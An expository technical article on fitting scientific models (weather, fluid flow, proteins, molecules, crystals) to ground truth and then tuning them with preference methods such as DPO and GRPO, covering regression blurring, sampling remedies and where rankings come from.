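# Fitting scientific models to data and then tuning them on preferences: how the two stages work and how they fail

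## Two stages of training and why scientific models use them

A scientific foundation model is a large model that researchers train on broad data from a scientific field and then adapt to many tasks in that field, such as forecasting weather, simulating fluid flow, or proposing proteins, molecules and crystals. Developers train some of these models in two stages. First they fit the model to measured or simulated values. Then they have it produce several outputs for the same input, rank or score them, and use the results to adjust the model.

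*Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026) describes FitzRoy, a rain forecasting model trained in two stages. The team first fitted it to past weather over the continental United States until it could generate realistic hourly rain maps. In the second stage, they used past hours for which radar had recorded the rain. The model generated ten candidate maps from the same state of the atmosphere, a program scored each map against the rain that fell, and the next update made the better maps more probable and the worse ones less probable. This ranking can't be done at forecast time because the rain has not fallen yet, so any improvement from it has to be stored in the model's parameters. When the team removed components of the system one at a time, removing the second stage reduced forecast skill the most.

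### The basic terms

The *fitting stage* trains the model to reproduce *ground truth*, the measured or simulated value used to check a prediction. Regression reduces a distance between prediction and truth, usually the squared error. Maximum likelihood raises the probability that the model assigns to the true output. The choice matters later because a plain regression model returns one value per input, whereas a likelihood-trained generator returns a probability distribution from which one can draw any number of different samples.

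The *preference stage* starts from the fitted model and changes it according to a ranking or score of candidate outputs. A *reward* is a number attached to an output, and training in this stage changes the model so that its outputs have higher rewards. A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same input $x$, one marked better than the other, usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. Rewards are easy to convert into pairs, since the output with the higher reward wins, but the pairs don't record the size of the gap.

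Researchers often can't compute the quality they want, so they compute a *proxy*, a score that stands in for it. A learned model's estimate of a crystal's energy is a proxy for whether the crystal would be stable in a laboratory. FitzRoy's score is partly a proxy too, even though it uses real radar data. It measures whether forecast rain above certain intensities falls in roughly the right area and about as often as it should, but someone deciding whether to evacuate a campsite needs more from a forecast than that.

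The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the fitted model. During the preference stage, training compares the changing model with this copy and penalizes it for moving away. The most common penalty is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the tuned model's output distribution departs from the reference model's. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the reference model as the model that keeps the tuned one from deviating too far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes it as a behavioural prior that holds optimization near a model which already generates plausible language. The same description fits FitzRoy, except that its reference model generates rain maps instead of language.

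*Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for calling models "foundation models" without showing the breadth that the term implies. It proposes reserving the term for a data-driven model that has been trained on a broad range of physical systems and that generalizes across problems, geometries, tasks and physical conditions without retraining from scratch. Several models that have gone through a preference stage would fail this test. FitzRoy forecasts precipitation over one country, and some of the molecule generators are small. The two-stage recipe still works the same way in all of them, because it requires only a fitted model to start from.

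### From language models to science

The recipe comes from language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave it its best-known form, building on earlier work with simulated robots and Atari games. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model on about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they tuned the language model to raise the predicted reward, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization).

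The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The tuning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which the team called an "alignment tax". They reversed most of the drop by mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of the original training text. Scientific models now use the same method, called a *supervised anchor*, in which a ground-truth loss stays in use during the preference stage.

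A year later, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) simplified the procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains directly on preference pairs with a classification loss. It keeps the reference model, and they give two reasons for penalizing departures from it, neither specific to language: a learned reward is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a handful of high-reward answers.

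Researchers adopted the template for scientific models in the years after these two papers. In an early example, published within five months of DPO, Park, Sahni and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models that write molecules as strings of characters, in *Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models*. They sampled 100,000 molecules from a fitted generator and sorted them with a pass/fail filter for unwanted chemical groups, weight and a few other properties. They then trained the generator using the molecules that passed as preferred examples and those that failed as rejected ones. The share of generated molecules that passed rose from 52% to 93% for one architecture and from 53% to 87% for another, and almost all the strings still described valid molecules.

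The weights of ProteinDPO, a protein model described in *Aligning protein generative models with experimental fitness via Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), appeared in 2024. *Towards a foundation model for Type IIB flux vacua* (2026) applies the same two-stage template to string theory, where a pretrained generator proposes lists of whole numbers that specify candidate solutions. It uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores several outputs for one input and reinforces those above the group's average. In this variant, the frozen reference model also selects which number to fill in next, and the model being trained selects its value.

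### What changes when there is a right answer

Preference training suits language because many questions have no single correct reply. A human rater who cannot write the ideal summary can still tell which of two summaries is better. In science, there often is an ideal answer, either a number or a field (a value at every point of a grid). For example, radar may have measured how many millimetres of rain fell at a given place in a given hour.

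This invites an obvious objection. If the truth is on file, why bother with rankings? One could just go on fitting.

Scientific models use the second stage partly because the fitting loss may measure the wrong thing. Regression blurs the possible outcomes by averaging over them. Pointwise error makes this worse because it scores a sharp, realistic storm in slightly the wrong place below a smeared one, which forecasters call the double penalty. A ranking can use a score that tolerates the small displacement. Some errors also appear only in a *rollout*, a forecast made by feeding the model's own output back in as the next input, while ordinary fitting trains the model to predict only one step ahead. And for a new molecule or protein, there is no known correct answer to fit, so one can only score the proposal.

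The word "preference" is slightly misleading here, because it rarely refers to anyone's taste. Park and colleagues used only feedback that a computer could produce, and suggested labels from working chemists as future work. *Guiding Generative Protein Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes replacing human feedback with an external oracle, which might be the protein's fold, its predicted stability or its measured binding strength. *EPO* (2025) ranks a protein generator's samples by their energy. According to *APO* (2026), a method called FlowDPO marks the sample closer to the true structure as the winner. *APO* itself uses physical and geometric scores instead of the true structure.

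A distance to a measured structure and a score from a trained classifier are very different kinds of evidence, but both are numbers, and the update treats them alike. In a second experiment, Park and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,485 laboratory measurements to predict whether a molecule blocks EGFR, a protein involved in cancer. They used it to label the generator's samples for DPO. The share of molecules predicted to be active rose from 9% to 79% in the better of two models. However, the same classifier supplied the labels and measured the improvement, so the 79% shows how well the generator learned to produce molecules that the classifier labels active, not how many of them block EGFR.

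Physical predictions also leave less room for error than chat answers. Two chat answers can be equally good with hardly a word in common, but an error of a few percent can make a physical prediction useless. Binding energies in crystals are a few electronvolts per atom, while the gap between a stable compound and one that decomposes is often a few hundredths of an electronvolt. A one percent error in a binding energy of five electronvolts is 0.05 electronvolts, which can be as large as that gap.

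Repeated steps make this worse. If each step of a rollout enlarged the existing error by 10%, twenty steps would make it almost seven times larger. *ReAl* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in models that predict fluid flow and similar systems. Random sampling adds small errors to the fine detail at every step, and over a long forecast these accumulate until they degrade the large-scale prediction too.

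### Four steps and three ways to fail

Whatever the science, the pipeline has the same four steps.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Measured or simulated data | Regression or maximum likelihood | Fitted model, plus a frozen copy as reference model | Blurred or biased predictions |
| Sample | One input and the fitted model | Draw several outputs or run several rollouts | A group of candidates | Candidates too alike to rank, or all of them poor |
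| Rank | Candidates, with ground truth or a proxy | Compute rewards, or mark one of two as better | Rewards or preference pairs | The score favours the wrong property |
| Update | Rewards or pairs, and the reference model | Make better outputs more probable, at a cost for leaving the reference model | Tuned model | Damage to whatever the score leaves out |

Some teams run the last three steps once, on a fixed set of samples, as Park and colleagues did. Others repeat them, so that each new group of candidates comes from the updated model. Either way, the preference stage can be short. Fitting FitzRoy's rain-map generator took 48 passes through 167,000 records, and the preference stage that followed took about a third of a pass through 39,000 hourly records.

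Even a short training stage can lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if the reward is an energy predicted by a learned model, training will favour structures with low predicted energy, and some of those predictions will be wrong.

*Drift* is an unintended change in the model's behaviour away from the fitted model. *Multi-domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design* (2025) gives an example from drug generators. Preference training improved the generated molecules' scores for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and predicted binding, but the share of chemically valid molecules fell by 10–20%, compared with less than 5% for models that got ordinary fine-tuning. Drift can also reduce the *spread*, which is how much a model's sampled outputs for one input differ from each other.

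The remaining failure is that the tuned model does better on the chosen score but predicts less accurate numerical values. This can happen because rankings record which candidate is better but not how far the candidates are from the truth. For example, if ten forecasts are all much too warm, one of them still ranks first.

None of this is inevitable. Sener and colleagues compared FitzRoy before and after its preference stage and found no loss of realism in how often it predicted rain or in the fine structure of its maps. As precautions, they had used a KL penalty towards the frozen model and a small supervised anchor.

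### Strict and looser cases

Results from one kind of model may not hold for another, so it helps to group models by how they were fitted and where the ranked outputs came from.

In the strict case, developers fit a model by regression on ground truth and then tune it using preferences about its own outputs. A regression model gives only one answer per input, so developers also need a way to produce different answers for the same input that can be ranked.

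ReAl comes closest to the strict case, in which the regression model itself is tuned. Xu and colleagues start with a predictor trained on mean squared error and freeze it. A second network, the refiner, adds random fine-scale corrections to each prediction. They run several rollouts from the same starting state, score each by its squared error against ground truth at the final step, and use the scores to update the refiner, with both a reference model and a supervised anchor in place. This setup has all the parts of two-stage training, but the predictor never changes, so ReAl is evidence about tuning a correction on top of a regression model, which is a milder intervention than tuning the model itself. Xu and colleagues believe they are the first to tune long rollouts of this kind by reinforcement learning. If they are right, there is little evidence for the strict case.

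Likelihood-trained generators are a looser but much more common case. They include the molecule generators of Park and colleagues and FitzRoy's rain-map generator, which learned by assigning probability to the true content of hidden patches. Sampling is built into these models. Generators of molecular structure that use diffusion or flow matching (methods that turn random noise into a sample step by step) are a borderline case. Their training loss is often a squared error, as in regression, but they produce a distribution over structures rather than one best estimate, so they fit better with the likelihood-trained group.

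In the other looser case, the preferences come from laboratory data. ProteinDPO used pairs built from experimental results, according to *De Novo Molecular Design Enabled by Direct Preference Optimization and Curriculum Learning* (2025). *Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* applies DPO to more than a million stability measurements across 1,000 protein domains. *Conditioning Protein Language Models Using High-Throughput Sequence-Fitness Data Collection* uses over 100,000 measured variants of one enzyme family. These rankings are based on real measurements, which is a considerable advantage over a proxy. But the ranked proteins are the ones somebody chose to make and measure. The model might never have proposed them, and they may not include the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

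The following sections label each example as strict, likelihood-trained or based on laboratory data. ReAl counts as strict, with the reservation about its frozen predictor.

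## What fitting to ground truth teaches, and how a fitted model is made to produce alternatives

A few lines of algebra show why regression averages over the possible outcomes and how much detail is lost as a result. Developers have to get around this averaging before preference tuning can start, because it produces identical outputs, which can't be ranked.

### Squared error leads to the average

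Suppose a model receives an input $x$, such as today's weather, and returns a forecast $g(x)$ of some quantity $y$, such as tomorrow's rain in one town. Days with the same $x$ can end differently, since the input never describes the atmosphere completely. Let $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ be the conditional mean, the average outcome over all days with that input. Writing the error as $y - g = (y - m) + (m - g)$ and squaring it gives

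$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2 \mid x] + (m-g)^2 .$$

Squaring also produces a cross term, $2(m-g)\,\mathbb{E}[y-m \mid x]$, which is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term on the right is the scatter of the outcomes around their mean, which no forecast can reduce. The second term is smallest, at zero, when $g = m$, so the conditional mean is the best predictor under squared error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) uses the same steps to show that no weighted combination of forecasts can beat it. *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (2026) states the result as a theorem and adds that other scoring rules lead to other summaries of the possible outcomes.

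Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 20 mm of rain on town A or town B, and today's weather gives no hint which. The best regression forecast is the conditional mean, 10 mm for each town, an outcome that never happens. The table shows the squared error summed over both towns.

| Forecast (A, B) | Error if the storm hits A | Error if it hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm, 10 mm | 200 | 200 | 200 |
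| 20 mm, 0 mm | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 0 mm, 0 mm | 400 | 400 | 400 |

A forecast of 20 mm on A is realistic, but if the storm goes to B, the forecast incurs the double penalty of 400 for the rain it missed in B and 400 for the rain it wrongly predicted in A. That is twice the error of forecasting no storm. Averaged over the two outcomes, the sharp forecast does no better than the dry one, and the blurred forecast has a lower error than either.

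The blurred forecast does get the total right, at 20 mm. What it loses is variability. *MUNDO* (2026), a paper on recovering fine-grained time series from coarse ones, gives the size of the loss using the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[m(x)] = \mathrm{Var}[y] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)] .$$

Over many such storms, the rain in town A has a variance of 100 mm², but the forecast for A never changes. A flood warning set to go off when the forecast reaches 15 mm would never sound, even though one of the towns gets 20 mm in every storm.

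### Blurred fields and missed extremes

On a real weather map, the blurring depends on the size of the feature. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how much of it squared error favours. Let the truth vary with standard deviation 1 and the forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is

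$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\rho\sigma ,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast has half the real amplitude and an error of 0.75. A forecast with the full amplitude has an error of 1, the same as a completely flat one.

They applied this formula separately to waves of each length on the map. Training preserves most of the amplitude of large weather systems, which are fairly predictable days ahead, but shrinks small features, which are less predictable. The formula also matched what happened during the training of GraphCast, a global weather model fitted with squared error. The amplitude of its 400 km temperature waves closely followed their correlation with the truth.

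GraphCast's grid points are about 28 km apart at the equator, but its five-day forecasts lose a quarter of the energy in waves about 1,250 km long. Its five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it far too weak. Rollouts increase the blurring because each step blurs the output of the last. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) found this compounding in satellite cloud forecasts only three hours long, where the smoothing became significant at scales below 100 km.

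Missed extremes are harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two other deterministic AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that such models are structurally limited in unprecedented conditions. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern. In the two-town example, the forecast for A is 10 mm on every day when A gets 20 mm. Judged on those days alone, it looks badly biased, although no other forecast has a lower expected squared error. Other evaluations also conflict with Zhang's result, including one cited in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), in which AI models did slightly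 better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

A fairer test uses AI models that sample many possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for heat over land in 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. Between 39% and 45% of observed heat records lay above every member of the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for an AI diffusion model. After a standard statistical correction, the physics ensemble missed only 9–16%, so the comparison doesn't show that AI forecasts records better than physics-based models can. But it suggests that the muted extremes come largely from averaging rather than from a general inability of learned models to go beyond past records. The evidence is weaker for wind, where Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI ensembles' advantage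 shrank for larger records and longer forecasts.

It is possible to cure the blurring without any sampling. For waves of a given length, with energy $P_x$ in the forecast and $P_y$ in the truth and correlation $C$ between them, squared error splits into

$$\left(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_x P_y}\,(1-C) .$$

Training can lower the second term by shrinking $P_x$, which produces the blur. Subich and colleagues replaced $\sqrt{P_x P_y}$ with the larger of $P_x$ and $P_y$, so shrinking the forecast below the truth no longer helps. After 26 GPU-days of fine-tuning with the new loss, GraphCast's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to about 160 km, although resolution is now limited by excess noise instead of missing energy. Its cyclones were about as strong as those in the reference data, and their positions were as accurate as before. But the model still returns one map per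 input, so for the two towns it might predict a sharp storm over A, and would then predict the same storm every time.

### Why a regressor gives nothing to rank

A deterministic regressor run ten times on the same input returns ten identical forecasts. Each one scores the group average, so a method like GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and DPO has no preferred and rejected forecasts to compare.

*MUNDO* notes that the output distribution of any deterministic rule is a single point, so the regressor gives all its probability to its one output. Even if someone supplied a better forecast from elsewhere, the update could not make it more likely, because the regressor gives that forecast zero probability.

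One formal workaround is to treat the model's output distribution as a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the prediction, since minimizing squared error is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the data under that Gaussian. Samples from it would be the blurred map plus independent noise at each grid point, so ranking them would mean choosing between patterns of noise. Another option is to train several copies of the model or to start it from slightly different inputs. Subich and colleagues describe an ensemble of 29 independently trained copies that was well calibrated, although each member was still too smooth. Both methods produce different forecasts to rank, but the variation comes from outside the model, so there is still no probability for the update to change.

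Developers therefore need a model that can sample, and sampling has a price of its own under squared error. Suppose a candidate $s$ comes from exactly the right distribution of outcomes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-s)^2 \mid x] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) ,$$

which is double the error of the conditional mean, because both the truth and the sample scatter around it. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is about 1.41 times as large. In the two-town example, a sampled storm has an average error of 400, against 200 for the blurred forecast. Averaging $K$ samples reduces the factor from 2 to $1 + 1/K$. A higher RMSE after the switch to sampling is thus no proof of a worse model, and a reward based on squared error can push the samples back towards the average.

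### Remedy (a): sample what the regressor missed

In ReAl, Xu and colleagues leave the regressor frozen and train only the refiner that corrects it. Let $u_n$ be the current state of a fluid, $u_{n+1}$ the true next state and $\bar{u}_{n+1}$ the regressor's prediction. The refiner's target is the residual

$$r = u_{n+1} - \bar{u}_{n+1} .$$

The refiner uses flow matching, so what it learns is a velocity that carries noise towards a sample. For each training example, the program draws Gaussian noise $z_0$ and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and takes a point on the straight line from the noise to the residual:

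$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\, r .$$

As $\tau$ increases, this point moves at the constant velocity $r - z_0$. The refiner $v$ receives the point, the value of $\tau$, the current state and the regressor's prediction, and training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| v(z_\tau, \tau \mid u_n, \bar{u}_{n+1}) - (r - z_0) \right\|^2 .$$

To make a forecast, the program starts from fresh noise, follows $v$ from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$, and adds the result to $\bar{u}_{n+1}$, so different noise gives a different forecast.

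This loss is also a squared error, so the refiner still averages, but over velocities at a point along the path rather than over finished outcomes. For the two towns, the regressor predicts 10 mm each, so the residual is either (+10, −10) or (−10, +10). At $\tau = 0$, the point is pure noise and carries no information about which residual it will become, so the best velocity aims at the midpoint between them. A little later, the point lies slightly closer to one residual. That outcome is now more likely, so the velocity bends towards it. Each noise sample therefore ends as a storm over either A or B, depending on which side it started.

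Xu and colleagues tested the refiner on RealPDEBench, a benchmark that pairs flow simulations with real measurements. The refiner has about 5 million parameters, while the regressors have at least 30 million. Each forecast block covers ten frames. On the Controlled Cylinder dataset, the refiner alone lowered the RMSE of the first block from 0.0100 to 0.0093, but it raised the RMSE later in the rollout, from 0.0227 to 0.0243 in the fifth block and from 0.0320 to 0.0331 in the tenth. ReAl therefore adds an alignment step, which tunes the refiner on whole rollouts.

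The damage depends on the regressor. Xu and colleagues broke down the results for this dataset by architecture and found that the refiner raised the fifth-block error for only one of four regressors, a Fourier neural operator, from 0.0229 to 0.0331. It lowered the error for the other three, and the two weakest improved the most, one from 0.0483 to 0.0268.

The refiner's reduction of the squared error in the first block shows that the regressor hadn't reached the conditional mean, since adding random samples to a true conditional mean can only raise that error. The refiner was therefore partly correcting error that the regressor could have removed. Xu and colleagues' breakdown by frequency fits this reading. In the highest fifth of frequencies, the energy of the regressor's error in the first block was 121% of the energy in the true flow. A forecast with no fine detail at all would have scored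 100%, so some of the regressor's detail was wrong, not just missing. The refiner reduced the figure to 106%. That is still above 100%, but this measure includes the double penalty, so perfectly realistic detail in unpredictable places would score 200%.

### Remedy (b): turn the field into tokens

*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherCraft, a likelihood-trained model that uses the format of a language model. It converts each day's global weather, 69 variables on a grid with 1.5° spacing, into 37,800 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, then predicts the next day's tokens from those of the previous two days.

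The conversion uses finite scalar quantization, which is mostly rounding. An encoder network compresses the weather map into a smaller grid with 24 numbers at each position, divided into four groups of six. The tokenizer squeezes each number into a bounded range and rounds it to one of a few levels. With five levels, for example, the allowed values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so 0.37 becomes 0.5. Three numbers in each group have eight levels and three have five, so each group becomes one of $8^3 \times 5^3 = 64{,}000$ possible tokens. The levels are fixed in advance, so the tokenizer doesn't need to learn a list of allowed vectors as older methods do.

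The tokenizer does this at three resolutions. It rounds a coarse version of the compressed map, subtracts the result, rounds the remainder at a medium resolution, and repeats the process on the finest grid. Coarse tokens can record continent-sized patterns, and fine tokens add local corrections. A decoder network turns the sum of the three rounded maps back into a weather map. When Li and colleagues made each resolution encode the whole map independently, the reconstruction error was about 25% higher.

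A transformer then predicts the tokens in the same order, from coarse to fine. It assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, so the log-probability of a whole day's forecast is a plain sum:

$$\log \pi(\text{day}) = \sum_{\text{scales}} \; \sum_{\text{positions}} \; \sum_{\text{groups}} \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{coarser tokens, past two days}) .$$

For a longer forecast, one sums this quantity over the days. A regressor lacks it. A preference update can raise or lower it directly, and Li and colleagues later did so with GRPO to improve forecasts of extreme events.

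Within each resolution, the model samples all positions at once and independently. If the two towns fall in different positions and the coarser tokens don't determine where the storm goes, the sample could put rain on both towns or on neither. Li and colleagues also tried generating each resolution block by block, so that later blocks can depend on earlier ones. The day-5 error was slightly higher with this method, 0.3791 against 0.3707, so sampling positions independently didn't visibly hurt accuracy in that test.

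The loss of accuracy comes from rounding. Encoding and decoding a real weather map, with no forecasting, gives an RMSE of 0.0664, measured in standard deviations of each variable. On a smaller test sample, the errors were 0.93 K for surface temperature, 0.43 hPa for sea-level pressure, and just under 0.4 m/s for each component of surface wind. Li and colleagues trained the decoder with squared error, so the best decoder returns the average of all the maps that share the same tokens, which blurs any detail the tokens fail to record. More tokens help up to a point. Going from two groups to four cut the error by 25%, but going from four to eight cut it by less than 5% and doubled the number of tokens.

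For day-1 forecasts, the average of eight WeatherCraft samples had an error of 0.1453, compared with 0.1444 for the best regressor that Li and colleagues retrained on the same data. The squared reconstruction error is about a fifth of WeatherCraft's squared day-1 error. Reconstruction error matters less as forecasts get longer and the weather becomes harder to predict. From day 3 onwards, the eight-sample average beat every regressor in the comparison.

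### Remedy (c): generate the whole field

The third option drops the regressor and trains a diffusion or flow-matching model on the complete output. For flow matching, the path and the loss are the same as in ReAl, with the full state $u_{n+1}$ in place of the residual $r$. The sampler then also has to produce the large-scale patterns that a regressor already predicts well. Xu and colleagues avoided this option because they expected random variation in the large-scale flow to destabilize long rollouts.

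The full-output approach has done well in weather forecasting. Li and colleagues compared WeatherCraft with GenCast, a diffusion model, and Tyche, a flow model that takes only one step per forecast day. They used the fair continuous ranked probability score (fair-CRPS), which is the average distance between the samples and the truth minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. Lower is better, and a model can't improve its expected score by making its samples more alike or more different than the real outcomes are.

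| Model | Fair-CRPS, day 1 | Fair-CRPS, day 15 | Time for eight 15-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast (diffusion, many steps) | 0.0510 | 0.2400 | 452 s |
| Tyche (flow, one step) | 0.0515 | 0.2729 | 7 s |
| WeatherCraft (tokens) | 0.0602 | 0.2476 | 25 s |

Among these generators, GenCast had the best score at every forecast length. Its drawback is computing time, since it takes 39 denoising steps for each forecast day and a preference stage may need thousands of candidate forecasts. Tyche avoids most of that computation, but its accuracy drops in long forecasts, and it drifted too cold in a year-long run.

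### Choosing between them

| | Residual refiner (ReAl) | Tokens (WeatherCraft) | Full-output generator (GenCast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regressor | Kept and frozen | Not used | Not used |
| What varies between candidates | The correction | The token sequence | The whole field |
| Probability of a candidate | Not directly available | Exact for the tokens | Not directly available |
| Cost before any preferences | Extra error in some long rollouts | Rounding error in every forecast | Slow sampling, and random variation at all scales |

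For a team that already has a good regressor, adding the refiner is the smallest change. It needs only one small network, and the frozen prediction keeps the large-scale pattern in place at each step. Using tokens makes the preference update simplest, but it requires a new model and permanently discards some detail. That loss could matter if the preference stage is meant to improve temperatures by a few tenths of a degree.

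There is little evidence for choosing between the refiner and the other two. Li and colleagues didn't compare a residual model, and Xu and colleagues compared the refiner only with the regressors beneath it. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested both ArchesWeatherGen, which adds flow-matched residuals to a regressor much as ReAl does, and a small version of GenCast. Both are among the AI ensembles that beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length. But the two models differ in resolution and training years, and Van Velthoven and colleagues warn against attributing differences in skill to the modelling approach alone.

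Flow and diffusion models can be tuned on preferences without an exact probability for each candidate. The update has to use another quantity, such as the velocity-matching loss, which ReAl weights by how well each rollout turned out.

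## Where the preferences come from

When a fitted model can produce different outputs for the same input, the team needs a way to decide which are better. The most direct evidence is a comparison with the true answer or a laboratory measurement. A calculation from physics is less direct, and a score from a neural network is less direct still, especially when that network is the one being tuned. Whichever source the team uses, tuning on a wrong ranking trains the model to favor the worse output.

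### From candidates to pairs

Suppose a generator proposes five crystal structures for one chemical composition. A program estimates how far each structure's energy is above that of the most stable known arrangement, and gets 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 electronvolts per atom, where lower is better. Five candidates make $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$ pairs. Training can use all ten, only the pair of best and worst, or every pair with one candidate below some threshold and one above it. GRPO uses the five scores directly instead of forming pairs.

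Some of the ten labels are much safer than others. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, and the true gap between two candidates is $\Delta$, the chance of naming the wrong winner is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.05$ electronvolts, a true gap of 0.01 produces a wrong label 44% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. The rate falls to 24% for a gap of 0.05, 8% for 0.10 and 0.2% for 0.20.

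A team can therefore set a minimum gap and drop every pair below it, along with exact ties, which have no winner. But in this example, a minimum gap of 0.1 would remove every pair among the three best structures, so the model would learn to avoid bad structures but not how to choose between good ones.

For proteins, choosing pairs by the size of the gap between them has not helped much so far. *g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reviews two attempts. Widatalla and colleagues kept only pairs that were a fixed number of places apart in the ranking, and most distances worked about as well as random pairs. Maru mixed pairs with large predicted differences in stability with pairs ten mutations apart, and found no improvement over random choice. When the scores are noisy, a minimum gap still makes sense as protection against wrong labels, but not as a way to learn more from each pair.

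### Distance to a known structure

*3D Structure Prediction of Atomic Systems with Flow-Based Direct Preference Optimization*, by Jiao, Kong and colleagues, introduced FlowDPO, which ranks candidates by their distance to the true structure. FlowDPO belongs with the likelihood-trained generators. A flow-matching model generates the positions of the atoms from a crystal's composition or from an antibody with one of its loops missing.

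For each training input, the fitted model draws five candidates. Take a crystal whose candidates lie at distances of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45 from the truth, with two more that don't match the true crystal at all and count as infinitely far away. FlowDPO builds twelve pairs from them:

- In two pairs, the winner is the true structure and the loser is a random candidate.
- In the other ten, the program draws the winner from the candidates within 0.3 of the truth (here the first two) and the loser from all five. If the loser turns out to be closer, the program swaps them.
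- If no candidate had come within 0.3, the true structure would have won all twelve.

On average, six of those ten pairs compare a good candidate with a clearly worse one, and two compare the two good ones. The remaining two compare a structure with itself, because the published algorithm allows that draw. The algorithm also doesn't require a minimum gap between the candidates in a pair. This is reasonable here, since the program computes each candidate's distance from a known structure, so their order is almost never in doubt.

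Jiao and colleagues tested the tuned models on three sets of crystals. They generated one structure per composition and counted how many matched the known crystal. These are the results for the version of the model that did best overall:

| Crystals | Match rate before | Match rate after | Position error of matches, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perov-5 (5 atoms per cell, similar structures) | 52.29% | 53.94% | 0.0782, 0.0765 |
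| MP-20 (up to 20 atoms, varied) | 58.94% | 62.47% | 0.0621, 0.0606 |
| MPTS-52 (up to 52 atoms) | 18.91% | 20.27% | 0.1435, 0.1419 |

In this version, the preference stage mainly corrected some wrong structures and made the right ones only slightly more precise. Another version, which initially placed atoms less accurately, improved more in precision. Its position error on MP-20 fell from 0.1185 to 0.0898.

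The antibody results look similar. The team generated 20 structures for each of 19 test complexes. On H3, the most variable of the six binding loops, the average error fell from 3.66 to 3.32 ångströms, and the error of the worst of the 20 structures fell from 4.81 to 4.28. Before tuning, the distribution of errors often had two peaks, one for roughly correct loops and one for loops that the model predicted confidently but wrongly. Tuning shrank the second peak. One would expect this from a method that trains the model on its own mistakes, whereas ordinary fitting uses only correct structures.

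Jiao and colleagues also trained a plain regression model on a similar network. It was slightly worse than the tuned generator on H3, at 3.46 ångströms, but better on two of the six loops. On L1, one of those two, its error was 1.03 ångströms against the generator's 1.74, a ratio of about 1.7. Sampling alone would raise a perfect generator's error by a factor of only about 1.41, so some of the generator's error on that loop was real inaccuracy.

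Two features of FlowDPO's design make its gains harder to interpret. It generates candidates for the training inputs, whose answers the model has already seen, so the candidates probably contain fewer and milder mistakes than the model makes on new compositions. The true structure is also the preferred structure in at least a sixth of the crystal pairs, so part of the preference stage trains the model to imitate the right answer, as ordinary fitting does. The MP-20 tuning ran for 300 passes through the data, but the published comparison is with the model before those passes, not with a model fitted for 300 more.

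### Laboratory measurements

A measured melting temperature is about as direct a score of a protein's heat resistance as one can get. But the ranked proteins come from a dataset, not from the model, so the pipeline has no sampling step.

The largest example is StableESM, from *Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects*. It starts from ESM2, a protein language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in natural sequences. Larger models of this kind predict protein structure better but mutation effects worse. After DPO on the stability measurements, predictions of mutation effects kept improving with model size, and the models kept their ability to predict structure. The improvement carried over to protein families outside the measured set.

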